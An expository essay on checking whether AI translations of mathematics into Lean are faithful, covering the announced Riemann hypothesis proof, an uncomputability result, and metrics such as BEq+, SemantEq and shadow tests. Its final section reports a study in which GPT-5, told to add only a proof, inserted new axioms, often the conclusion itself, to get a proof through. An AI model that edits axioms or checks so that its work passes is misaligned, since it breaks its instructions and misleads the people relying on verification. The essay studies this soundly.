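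The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language, but it does not prove the inequality, and it proves none of the hypotheses outright. It lists what remains to be written and works through the simplest case in full. Rubinstein describes it as a work in progress and an aid to studying the proof.

Taken alone, the draft proves only that the Riemann hypothesis follows if all thirteen hypotheses hold. The Lean proof reaches the conclusion without assuming them, but that does not make them true. Someone has to match each one to something in the Lean code. If one is slightly too strong, it could be false, and the draft's argument would then fail even though its conclusion is true. The true conclusion would hide the mistake, as a true conclusion hid the wrong factorisation of the cubic.

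Someone could also state the thirteen hypotheses in Lean and derive each from the existing code. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated online guide, does something similar for part of the argument. It divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the source code. The hardest component proves an upper bound for a sum over primes on intervals from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. The next uses this bound to rule out zeros of the zeta function to the right of the critical line. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line, so none lie to the left either.

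The step from the bound to the Riemann hypothesis was checked separately, with the bound as an explicit assumption. A reader can therefore trust that half of the guide's explanation without understanding the other half. The guide is the best example so far of how to explain a very long formal proof in writing, because it shows which sentences the kernel has confirmed and which are a person's or a model's summary.

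Such an account would be easier to write if the proof were shorter. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same theorems, in a compact version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. The rewrite helps readers, but an explanation now has to specify which Lean proof it describes.

A model could also translate a Lean proof directly back into prose. Bastounis and colleagues object that someone would still have to check the translation, which is as hard as checking one from prose into Lean. They are right about the difficulty, but errors do less harm in this direction. Translating a faulty written proof into Lean can make a bad argument look verified. If a model badly translates a valid Lean proof into prose, the explanation is poor but the proof is still valid, and a reader who gets stuck can consult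 it.

### Whether it matters once the theorem is certified

For some purposes, a certified theorem is enough. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization." He lists the forced Navier–Stokes result among formalized theorems, and the mismatches give him no reason to remove it. The Riemann hypothesis is an even better example, because mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming it, and all of these now hold without the assumption, whether or not anybody understands why.

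Jessica Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, discusses a thought experiment by the mathematician Terence Tao. An AI system has produced a cancer treatment that has a formal certificate of correctness and has passed a phase 3 trial, but nobody understands how the system found it. Tao asked how comfortable people would be taking it. Critics replied that a patient with advanced cancer would obviously take it. They are right about the patient, who wants to get better. But the doctors would still want to know how the drug worked, since that could help them treat other diseases, and mathematicians are usually in the doctors' position.

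That is roughly Tao's view of mathematics. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes him as wanting less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion," which includes refereeing and exposition. The most valuable stage of digestion comes when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof." By this standard, digestion of the Riemann hypothesis proof has barely started. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Kevin Buzzard said. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the lecture theatre was close to overflowing when Thorne lectured on the proof at Cambridge, so many people want an explanation.

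De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight. On that definition, Alpöge's Lean code isn't a proof. This is partly a dispute about a word, because the Riemann hypothesis is true under either definition. DeMillo and Lipton's argument that mathematicians accept theorems through a social process is harder to dismiss. They add that posting a result is not the same as submitting it to that process, and call a collection of unread proofs "a sterile repository of dead logical artifacts." The work on the Riemann hypothesis since November suggests that they are too pessimistic, at least about famous theorems. Within two days a mathematician had written 265 pages about it. But few of the papers in OpenAI's October release are likely to get that much attention.

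An unfaithful translation does more damage than having no written proof, because it can mislead people about what they understand. Bastounis and colleagues say that a Lean-only proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be useful, though less valuable than a readable one. Their worst case is a wrong written proof that everyone accepts because a Lean proof of the same theorem exists. Students would learn a false explanation, and future AI models would train on it.

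In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he considers this "basically an appeal to authority." He won't say that he knows OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself, an attitude he takes from Descartes, who refused to accept anything he could still doubt. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists each step. Friedman sees Lean as a mechanical version of that sceptic and an unsatisfying substitute for a human one.

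His essay uses a small example to show what he thinks is missing. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle in three places, you fail, and in failing you see why it can't cross more than twice. A kernel can confirm the same fact without giving you that mental picture.

Friedman's standard is very demanding. Mathematicians constantly cite published theorems whose proofs they have never read, which is also an appeal to authority, usually that of two or three referees. Lean is more reliable than that, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the check. But his position gives a good reason to care about proof faithfulness. A reader of the Navier–Stokes paper who doubts inequality (10.19) would like to look up that step in the Lean code and see every detail. The Lean proof bounds the error differently, so the reader can't use it to check that inequality.

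Faithfulness also matters to people who want to use a lemma rather than the theorem. Suppose an argument applies the estimate in Lemma 8.6 ten times in a row. It uses 40 derivatives with the paper's version and 50 with Lean's. The difference may not matter for a function with derivatives of every order, but if the function has only 45, the argument works only with the paper's version. Someone who cites that version, believing that Lean has checked it, is relying on the written proof alone.

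Finally, credit depends on the argument. OpenAI started its work after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved the forced Euler problem. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public, though it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. In its defence, it says "our proofs differ significantly." The certificates establish only what each side proved, so assessing that claim requires comparing the arguments themselves. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result has two, one in the paper and one in Lean.

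## Whether faithful translation can be guaranteed by an algorithm

Better models might avoid mismatches like the one between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof, but Bastounis and colleagues argue that no model can eliminate the problem entirely. They prove that no algorithm can always resolve a certain kind of ambiguity in mathematical text, and they describe faithful translation by AI as "harder than any computational problem." The theorem is correct, but it matters much less for ordinary mathematics than that description suggests.

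### Problems that no program can always solve

The halting problem is to determine, for any given program and input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. No program can always do this. If a program H could, somebody could write a second program, P, that runs H on P itself, then stops if H outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if H outputs "stops". H would therefore be wrong about P.

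A weaker kind of solution is to run the program and display "runs forever" until it stops, then switch the display to "stops". The display changes at most once, so it is right from some moment on. But someone who sees "runs forever" can't know whether it is about to change. Mathematically, the right answer is the limit of a sequence of guesses.

Harder problems need several limits, one inside another. The Solvability Complexity Index (SCI) of a problem is the smallest number of limits that is enough. Ben-Artzi, Hansen and colleagues (2015), in *Can Everything Be Computed?*, illustrate it with infinite sequences and tables of 0s and 1s, whose entries an algorithm reads one at a time:

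| Question | The same question in logical form | SCI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the sequence contain a 1? | There is a position with a 1 | 1 |
| Does it contain infinitely many 1s? | For every position, there is a later one with a 1 | 2 |
| Does some column of the table contain infinitely many 1s? | There is a column in which, for every position, there is a later one with a 1 | 3 |

The question about infinitely many ones shows how two limits work. The guess is "yes" if the first n entries contain at least m ones, and "no" otherwise. As n grows with m fixed, the guess settles on the correct answer to whether the whole sequence has at least m ones. As m then grows, that answer stays "yes" if there are infinitely many ones and eventually becomes "no" if there are not.

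In the middle column, "there is" and "for every" alternate in front of a condition that a program can check. Logicians classify questions by the number of alternating phrases they need, in what is called the arithmetical hierarchy. A question with m such phrases needs at most m limits, and at every level some questions need all m. The halting problem is at the first level, because a program halts if there is a step at which it stops.

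### A number that may not exist

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook author who picks a polynomial pₑ, with variables n, x₁, …, xₖ, from an endless list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author defines nₑ as the least natural number n for which pₑ(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ. The author then sets rₑ = 1/(nₑ + 1) and remarks that obviously (rₑ + 1)² = rₑ² + 2rₑ + 1.

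The identity is true of every number, but rₑ may not be a number. If the polynomial is x₁² + x₂² + x₃² − n, the equation has a solution exactly when n is a sum of three squares. The numbers from 0 to 6 all are, but 7 is not, so nₑ is 7 and rₑ is 1/8. If a fourth square is added, the equation always has a solution, because Lagrange proved in 1770 that every natural number is a sum of four squares. There is then no least n without a solution, so nₑ and rₑ are undefined. A translator who didn't know Lagrange's theorem could easily miss this.

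The paper's own example is x₁ + x₂ − n, which also has a solution for every n, since x₁ can be n and x₂ can be 0. A model could still turn the passage into Lean code that compiles. Slightly simplified, the code is:

```
def B (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∀ x₁ x₂ : ℕ, x₁ + x₂ ≠ n
noncomputable def nₑ : ℕ := sInf {n | B n}
noncomputable def rₑ : ℚ := 1 / (nₑ + 1)
theorem square : (rₑ + 1)^2 = rₑ^2 + 2 * rₑ + 1 := by ring
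```

For a set of natural numbers, `sInf` gives the smallest element. For the empty set it returns a default value of 0, much as division by zero returns a default value. In Lean, nₑ is therefore 0 and rₑ is 1, and the theorem amounts to 4 = 4. Lean's output does not indicate that the textbook's number does not exist.

### The theorem and its proof

Let k be at least 9, and suppose a program lists all the polynomials in n, x₁, …, xₖ with whole-number coefficients. By the theorem, no algorithm can determine, for every polynomial on the list, whether nₑ exists. This would be true even if the algorithm could consult an imaginary device that solved the halting problem.

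The main step of the proof turns programs into polynomials. It comes from the 1970 solution to Hilbert's tenth problem, which showed that no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution. For any program P, one can compute a polynomial q such that P stops on input n exactly when q(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has a solution in natural numbers. Mathematicians don't know how to do this with fewer than nine unknowns, which is why k has to be at least 9.

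With this polynomial, the least n for which the equation has no solution is the least input on which P never stops. So nₑ exists exactly when P runs forever on at least one input. An algorithm that could always tell whether nₑ exists could also tell whether any given program stops on every input, which is strictly harder than the halting problem. If P runs forever on some input, a device that solves the halting problem could find such an input by testing 0, 1, 2 and so on, but if P stops on every input, the search would never end.

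Deciding whether nₑ exists has an SCI of 2, but Bastounis and colleagues raise it by complicating the definition. If nₑ is instead defined as the least n such that, for every z, the equation pₑ(n, z, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution, the SCI is 3. Each further alternation of "for every" and "there is" adds one more limit. No finite number of limits is enough for all these definitions together, so the combined problem has an infinite SCI.

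### From existence to translation

The theorem itself is about whether certain numbers exist. To connect it to translation, Bastounis and colleagues assume a translator that must always output either a faithful translation or the verdict that the passage cannot be translated, and must never be wrong. Their appendix explains that "any computational problem" means any problem with a finite SCI. Without that qualification, it would be false to call the problem harder than any computational problem, since no problem is harder than itself. Deciding which statements about whole-number arithmetic are true is just as hard.

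The paper also assumes that a faithful translator has to find out whether nₑ exists. This is debatable, because translating a claim doesn't normally require knowing whether it is true. Anyone can write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean without knowing how to prove it. In the same way, a translator could make the existence of nₑ an explicit hypothesis:

```
theorem square' (m : ℕ) (r : ℚ) (hm : IsLeast {n | B n} m)
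    (hr : r = 1 / (m + 1)) : (r + 1)^2 = r^2 + 2 * r + 1 := by ring
```

The hypothesis `hm` is that m is the least number satisfying B. If there is no such number, the theorem is vacuous, but a reader can see what it assumes. The textbook asserts that nₑ exists, while this version only supposes it. A stricter translator could state the existence of nₑ as a separate claim with `sorry` in place of its proof, which would leave the Lean version incomplete exactly where the textbook is.

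Mathematicians often name things that don't exist. A proof by contradiction may begin with "let n be the least counterexample" and end by showing that there isn't one. Such proofs cause no difficulty in Lean, because the counterexample enters as a hypothesis. So a passage about a nonexistent number can be translated faithfully. The translation above went wrong because it treated nₑ as an ordinary definition and let Lean assign it the value 0.

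### Whether it affects ordinary papers

The theorem shows only that every algorithm fails on at least one polynomial in an infinite list. For any single polynomial, nₑ either exists or doesn't, and someone may be able to prove which, as Lagrange did for the sum of four squares.

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, prove a related theorem about an AI that always answers and accepts every wording of certain arithmetic problems. They show how to construct a question that the AI gets wrong and that is at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's own program, if that program is written in MATLAB. A large language model's program includes billions of parameters, so such a question could be far longer than any mathematics paper. Shorter questions that the AI gets wrong also exist, but this bound gives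 no reason to expect them in a typical paper. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) discusses this theorem but does not apply it directly to language models, because they may not have the consistency that the theorem assumes.

In ordinary mathematical writing, an author who defines "the least n" with a certain property usually explains why such an n exists, and a good referee will ask for the explanation if it is missing. The translator then has to formalize an existing reason, which may be difficult but is not an uncomputable problem.

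Most ambiguities in real textbooks are of a different kind. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a linear algebra textbook. An exercise mentions a vector space V without specifying its scalars, because an earlier page explains that they can be real or complex. The Lean version in ProofNet, the set of undergraduate problems, allows only complex scalars. Reading the earlier page could have prevented this mistake.

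Feng and colleagues also tested whether models notice when such context is missing. They call an item "undecidable" if the available text allows readings that lead to different verdicts on the translation. This use of the term is unrelated to computability. When they withheld the context from 146 items, 85 became undecidable. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at recognising these items, identified only 28.2% of them and usually gave a definite verdict on the rest. This supports the practical concern of Bastounis and colleagues that models don't decline to answer when they should, but better training could plausibly fix this problem.

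Bastounis and colleagues describe a Meta project from the spring of 2026 as an example of an attempt to translate whole texts that went wrong. Meta claimed to have translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, and Hales lists the project among the milestones that made AI translation "a practical reality" this year. Members of the Lean community were much less impressed. One looked at a book for which Meta had counted 56% of the target statements as formalized and could not find a single formalized statement without a fatal error. Another found that, in algebraic geometry, the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib.

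Bastounis and colleagues blame a procedure that revises a translation until Lean accepts it and relies mainly on other AI systems to check its meaning. That seems right, but the explanation doesn't need their theorem. As they point out, a model that writes "prime" instead of "odd" turns "there are infinitely many odd numbers" into another true statement that Lean will accept. This error involves no uncomputable question, and a careful reader would notice it immediately.

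A worst-case theorem also does not rule out positive results for more limited kinds of text. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) prove in *The Faithfulness Gap* that, under assumptions they call mild, a limited number of tests is enough to learn what a statement means.

### Asking questions and declining

The theorem also applies to human translators, at least if they follow a fixed method. They have no general procedure for finding out whether nₑ exists either. But a person would probably ask the author, and a model could do the same. The author can explain what they meant, for instance whether the scalars can be real, but may not know whether nₑ exists. In that case, the author at least learns that the book has a gap.

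A better option is to let the translator decline to answer. It could search for a Lean proof that nₑ exists and for a proof that it doesn't, then report "I don't know" if it found neither within an hour. As long as Lean's logic is sound and the question is stated correctly, it would never be wrong about whether nₑ exists. Bastounis and colleagues (2024) prove that a similar system exists for the arithmetic problems they study. They also show that the system needs a time limit, because no program can determine in advance which questions the system can answer. They compare this to a person who tries a problem for a while and then gives up.

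Such a translator must sometimes decline even when a faithful translation exists. It can safely confirm only what a finite search can establish, so its confirmed cases are at the first level of the hierarchy, while the existence of nₑ is at the second. For infinitely many polynomials, therefore, nₑ exists but the translator would never confirm it, however long it searched. This limit is tolerable for a paper whose author has a proof, because the search can start from that proof.

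Bastounis and colleagues agree that a trustworthy translator must sometimes decline to translate, and they promise more on how to design one in later papers. Their theorem rules out a translator that always answers and is never wrong, but it doesn't rule out one that avoids all errors by sometimes declining.

### Translating the Lean code back into English

Another way to look for mistakes is to have a model translate the Lean code back into English and compare the result with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would still have to check the new translation. That person would also have to check whether its reasoning matches the original's.

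A match can be misleading because the second translation may undo the error in the first. Mathematicians usually read `sInf` as "the greatest lower bound", which for natural numbers is the least element. A model might therefore translate the definition in the Lean code as "let nₑ be the least n for which the equation has no solution." This matches the textbook, so the round trip would appear to have worked, but the second translation would have left out the default value of 0, which is the only thing wrong with the code.

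A mismatch is more informative than a match. If a sentence about odd numbers comes back as a sentence about primes, the writer will see that something went wrong. Someone who wrote (x − 1)(x + 1)² in the faulty proof about the cubic would get back (x − 1)²(x + 1) and could discover the mistake that the model had silently corrected.

Translation out of Lean is also easier in one respect, because Lean code has an exact meaning. A program could translate each definition by fixed rules, without a language model. It would define nₑ as "the least n for which the equation has no solution, or 0 if there is no such n." A whole proof in this style would be unreadable, but a theorem's statement and its definitions are often short enough. The uncomputability theorem doesn't prevent this, since the program doesn't have to work out what an author meant. The reader still has the hard task of comparing the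 result with the textbook, since the two definitions agree only if nₑ exists. But the words "or 0 if there is no such n" show the reader what to check.

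## How faithfulness is measured automatically

Researchers have tried to automate the comparison between a Lean statement and its written source. Mohammad and Sheikh provide a good test case, three Lean versions of the extreme value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." On the real line, a compact set is one that is closed and bounded. All three versions assume that K is compact and that f is continuous on K. Slightly simplified, the rest is:

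```
A:  K.Nonempty → ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
B:               ∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
C:  K.Nonempty → ∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

Version A is faithful. Version B is false, because the empty set is compact but contains no x. Version C swaps the quantifiers and becomes trivial, because x can be y itself. Lean compiles all three. Requiring a proof as well would rule out B but not C.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how far compilation rates overstate faithfulness. AI systems translated 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. A translation was accepted if it compiled and two model judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. In a single attempt, GPT-5.2 produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45 of them. When it could run its drafts through Lean and correct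 them, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback clearly helped, but the judges also rejected more of the translations that compiled, 76 instead of 9.

Taking many steps to get a translation to compile was a warning sign that it was unfaithful. When the agent had Lean feedback, the judges accepted 83% of the translations that took one or two steps and 12% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements take more steps, which explains some of this gap, but an agent that keeps editing until the errors disappear can also change what the statement means.

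### Comparison with a reference

If someone has already written a trusted Lean version of a statement, a program can compare new translations with it. The obvious test, proving that each implies the other, accepts far too much. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational." Mathlib has proofs of both, so Lean can prove that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. Versions A and C of the extreme value theorem are equivalent for the same reason. The test also gets worse as provers improve, because a strong prover can find separate proofs for more pairs of unrelated theorems.

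BEq restricts the proof to prevent this. Poiroux and colleagues developed a variant, BEq+, that needs no language model. To check whether a candidate follows from the reference, BEq+ gives Lean the reference as a theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof, then tries three strategies:

1. Run `exact?`, a tactic that searches for a theorem that proves the goal immediately, and accept the result only if it uses the reference.
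2. Match the reference's conclusion to the candidate's, then try to derive the reference's hypotheses from the candidate's.
3. Prove the reference's conclusion as an intermediate fact and try to finish from there.

It then repeats this in the opposite direction and counts the statements as equivalent only if both directions succeed. The original BEq also starts with `exact?`, but then uses a language model limited to eleven tactics.

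Poiroux and colleagues tested BEq+ on ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 pairs, each with a reference translation and an AI translation. People had labelled whether each AI translation matched the written problem, and 1,142 did. BEq+ had a precision of 98.0% (the share of accepted translations that were faithful) and a recall of 48.3% (the share of faithful translations that it accepted). It therefore accepted about 552 faithful translations and about 11 unfaithful ones, and missed about 590 faithful ones.

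A test that misses half the faithful translations is unreliable for judging any single one, but it can still rank systems well. Across 65 combinations of models and methods, BEq+ scores correlated at 0.97 with accuracy as judged by people, compared with 0.66 for the share of translations that compiled. Recall also depends heavily on the problems. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance*, a 2025 paper on a rival metric, reports that the original BEq accepted 47% of the faithful translations from miniF2F but only 16% of those from ProofNet.

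BEq+ misses two kinds of error. It accepts translations that copy a mistake in the reference, which matters because so many benchmark references are faulty. It can also accept a true statement with a different meaning, because the tactics that finish the proof may prove it from Mathlib without relying on the reference. Li and colleagues tested for this second error with 100 non-equivalent pairs, and BEq+ accepted 54, including all 18 in which one statement had an extra claim that was easy to prove. They had picked pairs likely to cause errors, so BEq+ would make far fewer on ordinary translations.

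Their own test, SemantEq, limits the steps a proof may take from one statement to the other. The proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite an expression with an equation or equivalence from Mathlib, add or fill in a variable, or weaken the statement, for instance by dropping part of the conclusion. A program then checks that the finished proof contains only these steps and uses the assumed statement. Proving version A from version C would require the extreme value theorem itself, which isn't an allowed step.

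SemantEq accepted none of the 100 difficult pairs. On the usable test pairs from ProofNetVerif, it had no false acceptances and accepted 65.6% of the equivalent pairs, compared with 61.8% for BEq+. These percentages use corrected labels. Li and colleagues changed 102 labels from "equivalent" to "not equivalent", mostly after reviewing pairs that SemantEq had rejected. With the original labels, SemantEq has a smaller lead, 51.4% to 48.8%.

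GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote the equivalence proofs, and a program checked each one. Of 104 pairs that the review had classed as non-equivalent, the model proved both directions for 43 or 45 when the prompt asked for any proof that compiled. The program rejected all of these, while approving up to 81% of the equivalent pairs. Its perfect record on non-equivalent pairs is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems, since most of those pairs were picked for review partly because the same program had not approved both directions. A pair that it wrongly approved would probably have kept its "equivalent" label.

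### Testing what follows from a statement

Programmers test code by running it on examples, and one can test a formal statement by checking its consequences. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote such tests for 178 problems at postgraduate and research level in *SHADOWBENCH*, which calls the consequences "shadows". Suppose the intended theorem is that if m and n are even, then m + n and m · n are both even. Its shadows could be two theorems, one about the sum and one about the product. A translation passes if it implies each shadow and the shadows together imply the translation. A translation that leaves out the product fails the first requirement, and one that adds a further claim fails the second.

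In principle, this is still a test of logical equivalence, so any two true theorems should pass. It works in practice because the checks are short proofs, written in advance, that can rarely prove a missing claim from scratch. More than three quarters of them are a single `exact`. A language model drafted the shadows, Lean confirmed that together they were equivalent to the reference, and experts reviewed them. That took about ten minutes per problem.

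The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and a set of Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but passed the shadow tests for only 11.2%. To find out whether the tests were too strict, Han and colleagues had two experts judge the compiling outputs of six other configurations. The published rates imply that 43 of 242 outputs were faithful, and that the automatic tests did as follows:

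| Test | Outputs accepted | Faithful ones among them | Faithful ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | 242 | 43 | 0 |
| Three model judges with three votes each | 17 | 4 | 39 |
| BEq+ | 20 | 8 | 35 |
| Shadow tests | 40 | 40 | 3 |

The shadow tests were far better than the alternatives. BEq+ agreed with the experts on 80.6% of the outputs, but a test that rejected everything would have agreed on 82%. BEq+ compares only the final theorem, ignoring the accompanying definitions that these longer problems often need. On ProofNet's shorter exercises, the share of translations that compiled was on average only 2.1 points higher than the share that passed shadow tests. Compilation is therefore a reasonable proxy for faithfulness on some benchmarks but almost useless on others.

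Shadow tests require a trusted reference, which a new theorem usually lacks. Mohammad and Sheikh propose a method that starts from the written statement alone. A language model writes "probes", which are short statements that should or should not follow from the theorem, and a model translates them into Lean. A prover then has up to 30 seconds to derive each probe from the candidate translation. The score, between 0 and 1, reflects how many probes behaved as expected, and a person should review translations that score in a middle range. For example, a function that is continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. A translation that omits "closed" wrongly implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints, so it fails a probe for that case.

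The probes detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations in a benchmark, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. A model judge detected 63.3%. The benchmark favours the probes, because the researchers made the unfaithful versions with the same kinds of edits that the probes were designed to catch. But the method also did well on 384 translations by an AI system. Its kappa (agreement beyond chance) with experts was 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the model judge and 0.81 between two experts.

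The theory behind the method is much weaker. Mohammad and Sheikh define a translation as faithful if it is provably equivalent to what competent mathematicians would accept. By that definition version C is faithful, although they use it as an example of an unfaithful translation. A perfect prover could derive every consequence of the extreme value theorem from C, or from "5 is prime", because those consequences are all true. The probes can show that C is unfaithful only when the prover is too weak to prove them without help, so a better prover could make the method worse.

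Their learnability theorem has the same problem. Suppose every unfaithful translation that a system might produce has at least a probability α of failing a random probe. Then

k ≥ (1/α) · log(1/(δε))

probes are enough to learn, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule that misjudges at most a share ε of the system's translations. Taking α = 0.31, which is their estimate for mistakes about types, and δ = ε = 0.05, the formula gives 20 probes. The assumption about α does most of the work, since it rules out any mistake that the probes would never expose. The prover must also settle every probe. Even then, "unfaithful" here means "not provably equivalent", so for a true theorem the rule only learns to tell true statements from the rest.

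Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge that some differences escape all probes. Their example is the theorem that a group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective, translated for monoids, which are like groups but need not have inverses. This translation makes the theorem false, although they believe it changes only the convention. Adding the two entries of a pair of natural numbers is a monoid homomorphism with a trivial kernel, since only (0, 0) goes to 0, but it isn't injective, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1. A probe with this example would have caught the mistake.

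### Learned scores and back-translation

An earlier approach was to train a model to score how well a Lean statement matches a sentence. *FORMALALIGN* (Lu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) did this with a 7-billion-parameter model. The score is the average of two numbers: the probability the model typically assigns to each token of the Lean statement given the sentence, and the similarity between the model's internal representations of the sentence and the statement.

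The main example is a problem about made-up units: 7 ligs equal 4 lags, 9 lags equal 20 lugs, and the task is to show that 80 lugs equal 63 ligs. A faulty Lean version concludes that 80 lugs equal the number 63. The representations of the written problem and the Lean code were very similar (0.94), but the model gave the code a low probability (0.25), so the average was about 0.59, below the threshold of 0.7. However, the model can also give a low probability to a correct but unusual translation, or a high one to a common mistake. The score also doesn't show where the mistake is.

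The test set consisted of correct pairs, each with 21 faulty alternatives. On theorems similar to its training data, the model picked the correct version 99% of the time, but on miniF2F's test problems it did so 65% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4. The abstract reports a lead over GPT-4 on miniF2F's validation problems, but the paper's results table shows GPT-4 slightly ahead there too. Some of the "faulty" alternatives only added an unused variable, which doesn't change the theorem's meaning.

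Back-translation into English can hide a mistake in the Lean code by undoing it. Version B, which is false, would come back as exactly the original sentence. Back-translation can also penalise a correct translation for being explicit. Version A would come back with the extra word "nonempty", which a strict comparison would flag. Back-translation should catch version C, though, because "every value of f is at most some value of f" is obviously a different claim. In Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark, it detected 66% of the quantifier mistakes but only 40% of the type mistakes, where the English often looks the same.

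### What the judges' votes are worth

The simplest method is to show one or more models the written statement and its Lean translation and ask whether the two match. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of their two model judges with those of human reviewers. Their full agent, which ran GPT-5.2 with Lean feedback, search and a drafting tool, produced translations that compiled for 198 of the 227 statements (87.2%). The judges accepted 131 translations (57.7% of the 227 statements) and rejected the other 67 that compiled. An expert reviewed a random sample of 70 accepted translations and confirmed that 67 were faithful. Three people reviewed all the rejected translations, and the majority agreed that 54 of the 67 were unfaithful.

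If 1,000 translations followed the same pattern, the result would be:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles and both judges accept | 552 | 25 | 577 |
| Compiles but at least one judge rejects | 57 | 238 | 295 |
| Does not compile | – | – | 128 |

About 30% of the translations that compile would be unfaithful, but only 4% of those the judges accept. The judges would also reject 57 faithful translations, so they would accept 577 in total, slightly fewer than the 609 that are faithful. Losing those 57 is worthwhile for someone who wants to avoid misleading statements.

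The estimate of 25 is uncertain because it comes from just three mistakes in a sample of 70, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 9 to 69. Only one person checked the accepted sample, and experts often disagree about faithfulness. One statement in the study is that a nonempty set of real n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies the hypotheses of the Lean version but not its conclusion. GPT-5.2 graded this translation 6 and Gemini 10, while the three people gave it 10, 5 and 2. Later checks in Lean showed that the majority of the human graders had accepted at least three unfaithful translations.

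Other audits on similar material support the judges. On 59 textbook statements from Harmonic's Aristotle, the same rule agreed with the majority of reviewers 54 times. In *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026), which used the same two judges, an expert scored only 3 of 138 accepted translations below the threshold. But this good record on undergraduate textbook statements didn't carry over to the research-level problems of Han and colleagues. There, a panel with Claude Opus 4.7 and newer versions of both judges accepted 17 outputs, but experts considered only four of them faithful.

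The audit rates can also change when the translator improves. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 grade translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements from each, and rejected 54 compiling translations in all. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those 54 and classed only four as translation errors. They attributed most of the others to mistakes by GPT-5.2, and some to textbook statements that were false or ambiguous. In one case, GPT-5.2 gave two essentially identical translations scores of 10 and 2.

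A simple formula explains why. If a share e of the compiling translations is unfaithful, and the judge accepts a share m of the unfaithful ones and rejects a share f of the faithful ones, then the share of its rejections that are justified is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

If m and f are both 10% and 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of the rejections are justified. If only 1% of the translations are unfaithful, that share falls to 8%. The table for 1,000 outputs would therefore be wrong for a much better translator, even if the judges were just as reliable. The review that found only four errors missed about one error in six on cases that people had labelled, and it did not cover any translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted.

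### When one model writes both the axioms and the proof

A model that has to translate a problem and then prove something about it may translate it into something easier to prove. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems. Each problem gives premises in English and a conclusion to be judged true, false or uncertain. The models had to write the premises as Lean axioms and the conclusion as a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. Mathlib doesn't prevent unfaithful translations here, because the model writes every axiom itself. Kim and colleagues call a translation error "gaming" if it makes possible a proof that a faithful translation would not allow, whether or not the error is deliberate.

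When the models wrote everything in one stage, they showed no sign of systematic gaming. When they were free to choose an answer, they could report "uncertain", and 94% to 98% of their "true" or "false" answers were right. When told to prove a wrong answer, they usually admitted failure. A model judge examined 124 proofs of wrong answers and found that 95 used a faithful translation.

Some prompts also contained a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. In those runs, 17 of 49 wrong answers rested on an unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of 75 in runs without the hint, which suggests a small effect. The researchers looked mainly at wrong answers and at problems for which a model had proved both "true" and "false", so they would often have missed unfaithful translations that led to the right answer.

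Kim and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem. In the second, it received that file with the original problem and had to add the proof without changing anything else. GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. They classified 105 of these cases, and in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed. The additions were easy to detect, because comparing the two files reveals every new axiom.

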